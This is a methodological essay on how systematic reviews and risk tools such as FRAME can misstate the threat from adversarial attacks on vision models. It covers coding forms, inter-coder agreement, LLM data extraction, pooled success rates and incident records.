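Some studies that meet no exclusion rule are still lost because reviewers cannot obtain the papers. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lost 25 of the 73 papers that passed its first screening, about a third, in this way. The tabular review lost eight of 83 at the same stage. If the missing papers are mostly in specialist engineering journals that a university does not subscribe to, the losses will not be random. Reviewers can ask the authors for copies and should list the papers they never obtained.

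The published counts do not always add up either. The one-pixel search returned 3,929 records, 657 from Scopus. Removing "duplicates" left 282. Unless Scopus listed many papers more than once, at least 375 of the removed records were not duplicates. Radanliev and colleagues began with 660 records and removed 312 duplicates, which should have left 348, but they screened 300. The difference of 48 equals the number of records from Google Scholar and preprints. They may have left out those records or made a mistake in the table.

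Rethlefsen and colleagues ask reviewers to report the number of records from each source and how they removed duplicates. Reviewers of physical attacks also need to compare versions of a paper before discarding one, because a later version may contain a camera trial that the preprint lacked. Kitchenham recommends keeping the unfiltered search results, which would let others trace missing records.

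### Industry reports and incident records

Academic databases may not contain companies' tests of their own products or commercial security researchers' findings. Reviewers call this material grey literature, which also includes technical reports and unfinished work. According to Rethlefsen and colleagues, literature databases are skewed towards English-language publications with positive results, and many conference presentations never become full papers, especially when the results are negative.

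Radanliev and colleagues searched Google Scholar and preprints to capture grey literature, but their criteria exclude blog posts and "non-scholarly reports". They could exclude a security company's detailed test of a production car because of where the company published it, even if it included more trials than an academic paper.

Grey literature has biases of its own, so reviewers should record what kind of source each result comes from.

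| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security company's report | Tests on current products | The company may publish only successes, or sell a defence |
| Manufacturer's test records | Failed attacks and details of the software version | The manufacturer chooses what to release |
| Recall, crash and incident records | Failures in actual use | The cause may be unproven, and nobody counts the failed attacks |
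| Theses and conference abstracts | Small or negative experiments | Abstracts give few details of the method |

Incident records cannot show how often attacks succeed. Ten confirmed attacks on a product would show that the threat is real, but the attackers could have needed 20 attempts or 20,000. An empty incident database is also weak evidence of safety, because an owner whose car misses a road sign has little reason to suspect that a sticker on the sign caused the error.

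The search can be simple. Rethlefsen and colleagues quote a review that gained 22 references from a hand search of 22 government and research websites. They also recommend reporting whether reviewers contacted manufacturers, as medical reviewers do when they ask drug companies about unpublished trials. For attacks on cars, reviewers could ask carmakers, sensor suppliers and testing laboratories for any test with a real sensor, and specifically for attacks that failed. Companies may refuse, but reviewers can report how many they asked and how many answered.

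### Registering the protocol

Many of these choices affect the result, so reviewers should make them before they know which studies each choice would remove. Kitchenham warns that without a protocol written in advance, researchers' expectations may drive the selection of studies. The 2025 object-detection review, for example, chose articles partly for their "cohesive contribution" to the field. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a failed replication makes such a contribution.

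A public registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a dated copy of the protocol, which readers can compare with the finished review. For a review of physical attacks, the protocol should include the full search strings, the databases and websites, any cut-off by rank and the exact selection rules. It should also name the seed set and state the recall the search must reach, such as 18 of 20 known physical studies, and what the reviewers will do if it falls short. Registration gives other researchers a chance to object before the work begins, especially if the reviewers ask someone from robotics or the car industry to read the draft, but it does not fix a bad rule. A search limited to prestigious venues will still miss papers published elsewhere.

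Kitchenham recommends piloting the protocol, because the first version will contain mistakes. Reviewers could try the selection rules on 30 papers, including several that report failed physical tests, and check whether the rules exclude any of those. The protocol sometimes has to change later too, for instance when citation chasing turns up a search term that nobody had thought of. The reviewers should then rerun the search in every database, and record the date of the change and whether they had already seen the studies' results.

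## How coding a study hides what was tested

Reviewers code each study that passes the selection rules by turning its text, tables and figures into spreadsheet entries. The simplest spreadsheet has one row per paper, with a yes-or-no column for "physical" and another column for the success rate.

If a form has one yes/no column for physical testing and another for the success rate, a demonstration photograph counts as much as a field trial. Zhu and colleagues, who showed example pictures of their physical test but gave no rates, would get the same "yes" as Hartnett and colleagues, who filmed 22 videos over a desert. The success-rate column has room for only one number. If reviewers enter the highest, it will usually come from a test on image files, because digital success rates tend to be higher. The form also has no column for simulations, so one reviewer may enter a driving simulator as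 digital because there was no camera, and another as physical because the patch was on a three-dimensional car.

### Eight percentages for one attack

The 2024 study of commercial cars by Wang and colleagues shows how much depends on which number a reviewer copies. For FTE, one of the three attacks they tested, the paper gives eight overall percentages:

| Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|
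| 98.8% | Success against the model FTE was designed for, from the original paper |
| 98.7% | The same test with the rebuilt attack |
| 89.8% | Transfer to other models, from the original paper |
| 47.5% | Frames in which the model it was designed for missed a printed sign, up to 30 metres |
| 35.7% | The same for six other academic models |
| 11.0% | Estimate for those six models in a car that memorises signs |
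| 5.2% | Estimate for the model it was designed for in such a car |
| 0% | Drives past the sign in commercial cars |

Each figure measures something different, so a column headed "success rate" could correctly contain any of them. The choice of figure can also change which attack looks stronger. FTE transferred far better than the RP2 sticker in the original papers, but when Wang and colleagues tested both on the same six academic models, RP2 did slightly better (42.6% against 35.7%).

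### One row per experiment

Reviewers can only find patterns in what they record. In *Exploring Perturbation Patterns and Impact in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Sheykina, Palomba and De Lucia (2026) coded both how much change each attack makes and its impact, so they could report that attacks with similar amounts of change can differ widely in impact. To find out how results depend on the test, reviewers have to code the test in similar detail.

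Reviewers can show what a study tested by giving each experiment its own row. The coder starts a new row whenever the attack, target, test setting or definition of success changes.

| Field | What to enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | The team that produced the data | Some papers reprint earlier results |
| Test setting | What reached the model, and whether the test scored the model or the whole system | A test can be both physical and system-level |
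| Target | The academic model or product, with its version | Success on one may not carry over to the other |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, transfer or none | Outsiders rarely have white-box access |
| Distances and angles | The range, any separate results, and the light | An average can hide failure at the distance that matters |
| Independent trials | The number of drives, wearers or objects, with frames listed separately | Thousands of frames may show a single car |
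| Control | The result for a clean object and for a harmless patch of the same size | Covering an object can be enough to hide it |
| Success criterion | The exact rule or formula | Two rules can give different rates for the same recordings |
| Numerator and denominator | The counts behind the percentage | 3 of 3 and 300 of 300 are both 100% |
| Failures reported | Which conditions failed, or "not stated" | Readers need to know whether they see every attempt or only the best |

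The field for independent trials would have made earlier tests on commercial cars look different. Before the 2024 study, two papers had reported successful attacks on such cars, but Wang and colleagues confirmed with the researchers behind those papers that each attack had been tried only once.

Coders should also distinguish between "no", "not reported" and "not applicable". A study may have used a control that its paper doesn't mention, so reviewers can ask the researchers. Noting the page or table behind each entry lets a second person check it quickly.

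When reviewers split papers into rows, a paper with 30 rows could outweigh 20 papers with one row each. The rows also aren't independent if they share a car or a printed patch. Each row therefore needs a study number and a second number shared by all experiments that used the same objects or recordings. Reviewers can then count papers or experiments and see which results are related.

### The form for an aerial patch study

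The table shows two of the rows that Woo and Lee's paper would need, both for the strips laid on the ground around a car.

| Field | Digital test | Physical test, white car |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Woo and Lee | Du and colleagues |
| Test setting | Digital, model scored | Physical, model scored |
| Target | YOLOv3, an academic detector | YOLOv3 |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box |
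| Distances and angles | Stored images of a street from above | About 40 m, from above, in sunlight |
| Independent trials | Number of images not stated | One parked car |
| Control | Random pattern: 20.65% reduction | Frames without a patch, no random pattern |
| Success criterion | Average of each car's percentage fall in objectness | Average objectness with the patch, divided by the average without it |
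| Numerator and denominator | No counts; 85.51% reduction | No counts; ratio of 0.748 |
| Failures reported | Weaker designs included | All 11 conditions included |

A reviewer filling in a one-line form would probably record "physical: yes, success rate 85.51%". Each part of that entry has some basis in the paper, but the combination is false. The success rate was measured on image files. Another team ran the physical test, in which the strips lowered the white car's score by only about a quarter.

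Both figures measure how much the patch lowers the detector's objectness score, not how often it hides the car. Suppose a detector reports a car whenever the score is at least 0.5. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.60 is a 37% reduction, but the detector still reports the car. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 is only an 18% reduction, but the detector no longer reports the car.

The digital and physical formulas can also give different results for the same data. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's from 0.2 to 0.05. The digital formula averages the two reductions, 25% and 75%, to get 50%. The physical formula compares the average scores, which fall from 0.5 to 0.325, a reduction of 35%. Woo and Lee had a good reason for using a different formula outdoors, where it is hard to film exactly matching scenes with and without a patch. But part of any difference between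 their digital and physical results could come from the formula.

Coders should copy numbers from tables where they can. Woo and Lee's text gives 0.746 as the highest physical ratio, while their table has 0.748. This error is harmless, but a coder who works only from the text or abstract would also copy larger ones.

### The form for the commercial car study

Wang and colleagues' paper needs rows for at least three kinds of test. Each column below combines several rows of the full form to save space.

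| Field | Drives in commercial cars | Printed stickers, model they were designed for | Printed stickers, other academic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Test setting | Deployed system | Physical, model scored | Physical, model scored |
| Target | Four car models | One YOLO version per attack | Six detectors |
| Attacker's knowledge | Transfer | White-box | Transfer |
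| Distances and angles | From about 50 m at 5 mph, sunny afternoons | 0 to 30 m in six bands | 0 to 30 m in six bands |
| Independent trials | Three drives for each of 30 combinations | Number of recordings not given | Number of recordings not given |
| Control | Clean signs, displayed in every drive | No clean-sign rate given | No clean-sign rate given |
| Success criterion | No sign on display when the driver needs it | Model misses the sign in a frame | Model misses the sign in a frame |
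| Numerator and denominator | 6 of 90 | No counts; averages of 47.5% to 87.1% | No counts; averages of 35.7% to 42.6% |
| Failures reported | Yes, 28 of 30 combinations | Yes, by distance | Yes, by distance |

If the coding form has only one line for the result, one coder could enter 100%, which the abstract gives for the successful combinations, and another could enter 6.67%, the average over all combinations. Entering 100% leaves out the 28 combinations that failed, while 6.67% doesn't show that one car missed the sign every time with two of the stickers.

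In the full form, the drives take up 30 rows because the car, the sign or the sticker changes each time. Tests of attacks that make false signs appear would add more rows. The parked-car test of sign memory needs no row because it involved no attack.

Wang and colleagues also explain why they made only three drives per combination. Testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car model, including swapping patterns and driving back to the start. They estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. A coder who notes this under "independent trials" shows readers that three was a practical limit, though this doesn't make an estimate from three drives more precise.

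### Two coders and how far they agree

*Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review that found error rates of 15% to over 40% when a single reviewer extracted the data. Two people should therefore code each study independently, compare their entries and settle any differences, with a third person if necessary.

The percentage of matching entries can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders label 100 experiments:

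| | Coder B: digital | Coder B: physical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: digital | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder A: physical | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 experiments. But because both choose "digital" 90% of the time, they would often agree even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both coders would choose "digital" by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "physical" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is moderate agreement (0.41 to 0.60) on a widely used scale.

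Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If the coders agreed on 45 digital and 45 physical experiments and disagreed on ten, they would still match in 90% of cases, but kappa would be 0.80. When nearly all entries fall into one category, kappa can be close to zero even though the coders rarely disagree. Reviewers should therefore publish the whole table. In the first example, at least one coder chose "physical" for 15 experiments, which matter most to a review of physical attacks, and the coders agreed on only five of them.

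Krippendorff's alpha, which Arp and colleagues used when they reported agreement of 0.832, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the first example, Dₒ is 0.10 and Dₑ is about 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two coders, when some entries are missing, or when the entries are numbers and small differences should count less than large ones.

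Training doesn't guarantee high agreement between coders. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models (2026)* describes a review of 536 papers in which the coders had a standard form and a pilot phase, but their average agreement was only 74%. Unclear definitions are a frequent cause of disagreement. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, about a third of the audited "data sharing" labels needed correction, largely because people had understood the term differently.

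"Physical" can be misunderstood in similar ways, so the coding guide should settle borderline cases in advance. Under the definitions used here, a patch shown on a screen in front of a camera is a physical test, even if it isn't printed. A patch pasted into video of a real road is a digital test, and so is a lens flare that researchers measured once and then added to stored images. High agreement between coders shows that they apply these rules consistently, but not that their codes are correct.

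### What FRAME's accuracy check leaves open

Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of the records that GPT-4o had extracted for FRAME and found an average accuracy of 0.8. This could mean that a fifth of the entries in each record were wrong, or that 40 records were entirely correct and 10 entirely wrong.

A random sample of 50 also contains few physical attacks, about five if they make up 10% of the records. Even if GPT-4o labelled all five correctly, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy for physical attacks would be only 55%.

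A misspelled model name would do little harm, but three kinds of error would directly affect the comparison between digital and physical tests:

- **A digital result labelled as physical.** This could happen when a paper calls its patch "physically realisable" but tests it only on image files. It would make physical tests look more common and usually more successful.
- **A missed physical test.** A short camera trial at the end of a mostly digital paper is easy to overlook. The paper would then count as purely digital.
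- **A rate from the wrong table.** The label may be correct while the number belongs to another experiment.

Mislabeling a digital test as physical can distort the results of FRAME's risk formula. For both digital and physical attacks, the formula multiplies the success rate by a score for how feasible the attack is. Suppose an attacker cannot feed files into a system, so only a physical attack is possible, and its feasibility is 0.5. If the true physical success rate is 30%, the likelihood of a successful attack is 0.15. If the only matching record wrongly lists a digital success rate of 90% as physical, the formula gives 0.45 instead.

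FRAME's records also have only two fields for success rates, one digital and one physical. A simulated result has to go into one of them or be left out, and neither field records the number of trials. Some physical rates may be missing because the pipeline reads the text in figures but not the heights of unlabelled bars. Yan and colleagues, for example, gave their physical rates only in a chart.

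Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested GPT-4o on 36 medical studies. Its entries were free of errors for 81.6% of background items, such as study design, but for only 64.4% of outcomes. Most of its errors were omissions, which suggests that missed physical tests could be a bigger problem for FRAME than invented ones. Only 44.8% of the outcome entries were consistent across three extraction sessions. Asking the model to review its own answers raised its background score only to 85.0%, so FRAME's second prompt, which cleans up unclear entries, may not have helped much. Medical trials report results differently from attack papers, so these percentages are only a rough guide to FRAME's accuracy.

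### How well newer models extract data

Tests of newer models give very different scores, partly because researchers measure accuracy differently. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from medical reviews. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) and recall (the share of correct values that the model found):

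F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores ranged from 0.741 to 0.898 and depended more on the set of papers than on the model. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 for an open-source tool in a digital health review.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) covers papers more like those on adversarial attacks. The researchers had four language models extract 22 fields from 91 papers on AI for brain imaging, and counted an entry as correct only if it matched the human entry exactly.

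| Field | Exact matches, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|
| Publication year | 98.9% to 100% |
| Use of an external dataset, yes or no | 81.3% to 87.9% |
| Risk of data leakage | 26.4% to 81.3% |
| Sample size | 4.4% to 57.1% |
| Type of validation | 1.1% to 3.3% |
| Main performance result | 0% |

The lowest scores are misleading. All four models found the correct main result in at least 89% of papers, but wrote it differently from the human coders, for example as a decimal instead of a percentage. The score for validation type may have a similar explanation, because the models did well on the closely related question about external datasets. The errors in sample size are more worrying. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each model distinguished the main sample size from other numbers in the paper. In an attack study, a model could similarly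 enter the number of frames instead of the number of drives.

Newer models may do better than these. None of the tests covered the difference between digital and physical attacks.

### Using a model without losing the physical tests

Clear field definitions can matter more than the choice of model. Kosuri and colleagues compared short descriptions with full definitions that added hints, rules and examples. The full definitions usually helped only a little, raising F1 by a median of 0.014. But on one difficult form about diagnostic tests, Claude scored 0.724 with the full definitions and 0.247 without them. Kosuri and colleagues had refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews, so the gain may be smaller in a new review.

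A full definition of test setting would list the allowed categories and tell the model to look for a camera, a printer and a measured distance. It would also state that "physically realisable" describes a patch and does not show that anyone tested it physically. Elaborate software may be unnecessary. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis? (2026)* compared three approaches with six models on 90 papers and found that more complex methods gave no consistent improvement over a direct request.

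The human entries used for comparison also contain errors. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 differences between the models' entries and those from published reviews, in a sample chosen to include many errors. Only 30% were mistakes by the models, and in 27% the human entry was wrong, blank or incorrectly marked "not reported".

To check a model's work, reviewers need to sample each label separately. Suppose a model labels 100 experiments physical and 900 digital. Reviewers could check all 100 labeled physical and a random 100 of those labeled digital. If three of the digital sample include a physical test, the best estimate is that the model mislabeled 27 of the 900, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 77. A check of 50 records from the whole set would probably not reveal this.

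The person checking should also fill in the test setting, the number of trials and the result before seeing the model's answer. In Kosuri and colleagues' software, two people review each paper without seeing each other's entries, but both see the model's suggestion first, so a wrong suggestion could mislead both. Replacing the two people with two models carries a similar risk, because both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

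## How combined results misstate the threat

Even if reviewers code every study correctly, an average over digital and physical tests can misstate the danger, because it depends on how many tests of each kind researchers happened to run.

### Averages across settings

Suppose a review includes 90 digital results that average 90% and ten physical results that average 45%. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. The pooled success rate is:

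(90 × 90% + 10 × 45%) / 100 = 85.5%

The combined success rate of 85.5% is slightly too low for an attacker who can feed files to the model, who would succeed 90% of the time, and far too high for one who has to print the attack, who would succeed 45% of the time.

A meta-analysis usually gives larger studies more weight, which makes the problem worse. If each digital result comes from 1,000 images and each physical one from 20 trials, weighting by the number of trials gives a combined result of 89.9%. If the reviewers treat all trials as independent, the 95% confidence interval extends only 0.2 percentage points either way, so the estimate looks very precise even though the physical tests have almost no influence on it.

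Pooled rates can also create false trends. If the physical share of the results rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed, the simple average would fall from 85.5% to 76.5%. Readers might conclude that defences had improved.

They can even reverse a ranking, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, attack A is stronger than attack B in both settings, but its pooled rate is lower because researchers tested it physically more often:

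| Attack | Digital results | Physical results | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, averaging 95% | 10, averaging 50% | 72.5% |
| B | 90, averaging 90% | 10, averaging 45% | 85.5% |

### How success rates enter a risk score

The formulas in FRAME, the risk-assessment tool by Shapira and colleagues, show how a wrong success rate can affect decisions. For each mode m, digital or physical, FRAME multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, and then combines the two modes:

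L_m = F_m × R_m

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)

F_m is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the attacker can meet the attack's requirements, and R_m is the success rate from earlier research. The second formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attacks succeeds.

Take a roadside camera. Few outsiders could feed files into its software, so digital feasibility is 0.1, but anyone can put an object in front of it, so physical feasibility is 0.8. The digital success rate is 0.9. The combined likelihood depends heavily on which rate the assessor uses for physical attacks:

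| Rate used for physical attacks | Digital likelihood | Physical likelihood | Combined likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, the digital rate reused | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.45, from physical tests of the model | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.05, from tests of the whole system | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The choice of rate can also change the owner's priorities. With the system-level rate, the digital route contributes more to the risk than the physical one, even though it is much less feasible.

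FRAME would avoid the mistake in the first row because it keeps digital and physical rates separate, whereas an assessor who used a pooled rate from a review would come close to making it. But FRAME has no separate field for system-level results, so it could give 0.42 when the correct figure is 0.13.

If the dataset has exact matches for a system, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes its criteria step by step and takes a weighted average that favors closer matches. FRAME ignores the number of trials, so one exact match based on three drives would take precedence over 50 near matches with hundreds of trials each.

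FRAME's likelihoods are also not probabilities in the usual sense, so a likelihood of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of attempts would succeed. To calculate feasibility, FRAME multiplies the scores for an attack's requirements, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on its list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. If the products range from 0.0001 to 1, an attack with a product of 0.01 gets a feasibility score of 0.5. Such scores can still help rank attacks.

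The tool can also make a defended system look too safe. After adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old risk score by the attack's new success rate. In their example, a rate of 30% lowers the score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes the original success rate, so the correct multiplier is the new rate divided by the old one. If the attack had originally succeeded 60% of the time, the score should have fallen only by half, to 2.992.

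Three specialists rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across six real systems. However, they saw its rankings before judging them, and none of the systems was a vehicle or a robot. The ratings are therefore little evidence that FRAME estimates physical risks correctly.

### Attackers with too much access

Even when an attack is tested in the right setting, its success rate can overstate the danger if the experimenter gave the attacker too much access. In FRAME's dataset, 52% of the records describe white-box attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have the access these attacks require.

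Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain their model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% allowed the access needed for a black-box attack. The survey also asked how many inputs, or queries, an outsider could submit. The table compares the answers with the minimum number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks require.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
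|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Does not apply |
| No answer | 19.1% | Does not apply |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that most attacks need more queries than most companies allow. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, so by these figures it would be possible on at least 24.1% of the systems. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries would add only 4.8 percentage points, so the exact limit matters less than whether outsiders can submit anything at all.

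The 4.1% may also understate exposure to attacks that start from a known model. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) take someone else's model and train it further. An attacker who can download the original has a good surrogate for a transfer attack.

The survey is less informative about physical attacks. Someone who works on a car's camera software might answer that outsiders cannot submit inputs, although anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Grosse and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the real threat, because practitioners could report only the access they knew about.

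### The case for worst-case tests

Many security researchers would object to discounting white-box results at all. They would argue that a system's security must not depend on secrecy, because a model can leak and attackers can improve. Apruzzese and colleagues criticise much of the research as unrealistic, but they accept that nobody can rule out powerful future attackers.

There is good evidence that weak tests make defences look stronger than they are. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. It attributes their weakness to obfuscated gradients, which make standard gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust.

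Attackers may not need gradients to find the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type classifier, point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best. They treat this as a similar attack with a less efficient search. If they are right, a gradient attack in the laboratory can reveal what an attacker who can see the results might eventually find by trial and error.

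There are strong reasons to run white-box digital tests. For example, one small change that fools a model disproves the claim that no such change exists, whoever might use it. But the success rate in these tests is a poor estimate of the danger, because it does not account for how often a real attacker could deliver the altered input or whether the whole system would fail.

A digital worst case may not even be the worst case. A test searches a set S of permitted changes, such as pixel changes no larger than ε. If T is the set of changes available to a real attacker and R(a) is the success rate of attack a, then:

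max R(a) over T ≤ max R(a) over S, if every attack in T is also in S

The guarantee fails when the attacker has other options. A model could resist every small pixel change and still miss a sign with a large patch on it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says that it remains unclear how the standard assumptions about attackers apply to deployed vision models, and that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

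### Cheap methods that benchmarks leave out

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such methods in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to check features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the most frequently targeted websites, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that looked like attempts to fool the detector.

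The most common methods were changes to the style of the company name (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). Some pages had no logo. None of these methods requires computing gradients, and similar tricks against text-recognition software are decades old. Apruzzese and colleagues think the attackers relied on such simple methods, but they cannot be certain how someone made a page from the finished page alone.

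Their sample may also have favoured simple methods, because it included only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-optimised attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the analysts would never see that page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple methods can cause trouble for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that sophisticated methods are rare.

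A review that covers only gradient-based attacks would miss attacks that blur a logo. Suppose gradient-based attacks get past a well-defended detector 5% of the time, while blurring the logo works 40% of the time. The review would report a 5% success rate, but a sensible attacker would blur the logo and succeed 40% of the time.

Other safeguards can have the opposite effect. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam protection at Facebook. The first three look, in turn, for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the kind of classifier that academics usually attack. If each of the first three layers let through 30% of attempts and the attack fooled the classifier 90% of the time, only about 2.4% of attempts would get through all four, assuming the layers work independently.

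Reviewers can also misjudge how difficult an attack is. Researchers often measure this by the number of queries, and the organisers of a 2021 phishing competition used queries in their ranking. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries but did not finish until day 42. A solo entrant came third with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so their attack took less effort than the number of days suggests. But the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and expertise that either attack required.

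### What incident records contain

If attacks were common outside the laboratory, some should appear in records of AI failures. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In their conference slides, they report finding no evidence of real incidents caused by adversarial examples. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

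The collection has since grown considerably. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports would exaggerate the number of failures. Transport is among the most affected fields, but a report about a vehicle does not establish that anyone attacked it.

A newer paper may repeat older evidence. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy cited earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues when they wrote that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Reviewers should count such a statement as a repetition of the earlier finding.

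Researchers may also classify the same records differently. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) labels at least two cases from the AI Incident Database as untargeted adversarial attacks with white-box access. These labels could reflect newer cases or a broader definition, so reviewers should read the original reports before counting the cases.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared academic research with 320 incidents linked to the AI vendors in their study, drawn from 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024. Most of the 320 incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful output, while academics tended to study technical weaknesses. But the vendors mainly provided AI models, applications and development tools, so the comparison is less informative about cars and robots.

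They also found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no established policy for receiving vulnerability reports. An outsider who discovers a successful attack on one of these vendors' products may have nowhere obvious to report it.

Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only three described an evasion attack. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job applicants who adapted their applications to the system.

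In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), two of 28 organisations chose digital adversarial examples as the attack that would affect them most, and none chose physical ones. These answers show what worried the organisations at the time, which may have little to do with how vulnerable their products were.

Most real attacks may never reach an incident database. Suppose that in 100 attacks, victims notice 20% of the resulting errors, recognise 25% of those as deliberate, and report 10% of the ones they recognise. The expected number of reports is 100 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5. If the attacks are independent, the database has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

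### Eight cases from the real world

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight cases often presented as real-world attacks. Most came from the research organisation MITRE's ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems.

| Case | What happened | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | Text copied from the product's list of safe files made malware look harmless | Outsiders, who told the company |
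| Spam filter | A copy of the filter helped to design emails that got past it | Outsiders, who told the company |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Outsiders, who told the company |
| Translation service | A new model learned to imitate a commercial one | Academics |
| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern disrupted face recognition | Academics |
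| Speaker verification | An added sound made the system accept the wrong person | Academics |
| Search engine | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | A competitor, which denied it |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check | Criminals, who obtained $77 million |

Only the tax fraud was clearly a criminal attack on a machine-learning system. The two physical attacks, which used a hat and an added sound, were academic demonstrations. Raff and colleagues note that the hat's patch worked much less well on other face-recognition models and would draw attention to its wearer. The added sound apparently required a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone.

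A review can also underestimate the danger. A review of patch attacks, for example, would have excluded this fraud, one of the most damaging cases, because the criminals did not need an adversarial patch.

The eight cases cannot show what share of attacks cause harm. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. This suits a study of automated attacks, but it excludes simple methods that caused real damage.

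MITRE has since added more case studies to ATLAS and a way to filter techniques by maturity, which could help reviewers separate laboratory demonstrations from attacks by criminals. MITRE (2026) also describes tools for re-enacting attacks. The first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that the chatbot processes.

### Deciding whether a defence is worthwhile

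Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models yet, because these cost more to train and usually make more ordinary mistakes. They compare the cost of those mistakes with the cost of successful attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and s the attacks' success rate. If every error costs the same and training costs are left out, a robust model is worthwhile only if its loss of accuracy is smaller than:

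z = p × (s − (1 − A))

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so s = 1 and the limit is p × A. If the model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a company should accept an accuracy loss of up to 0.95 percentage points.

The limit on accuracy loss depends on the attack success rate. It is about 0.81 points at the pooled rate of 85.5% from the earlier example, but only 0.40 at the physical rate of 45%. A company whose attackers have to print their patterns would therefore accept about twice the accuracy loss that the evidence justifies if it used the pooled rate.

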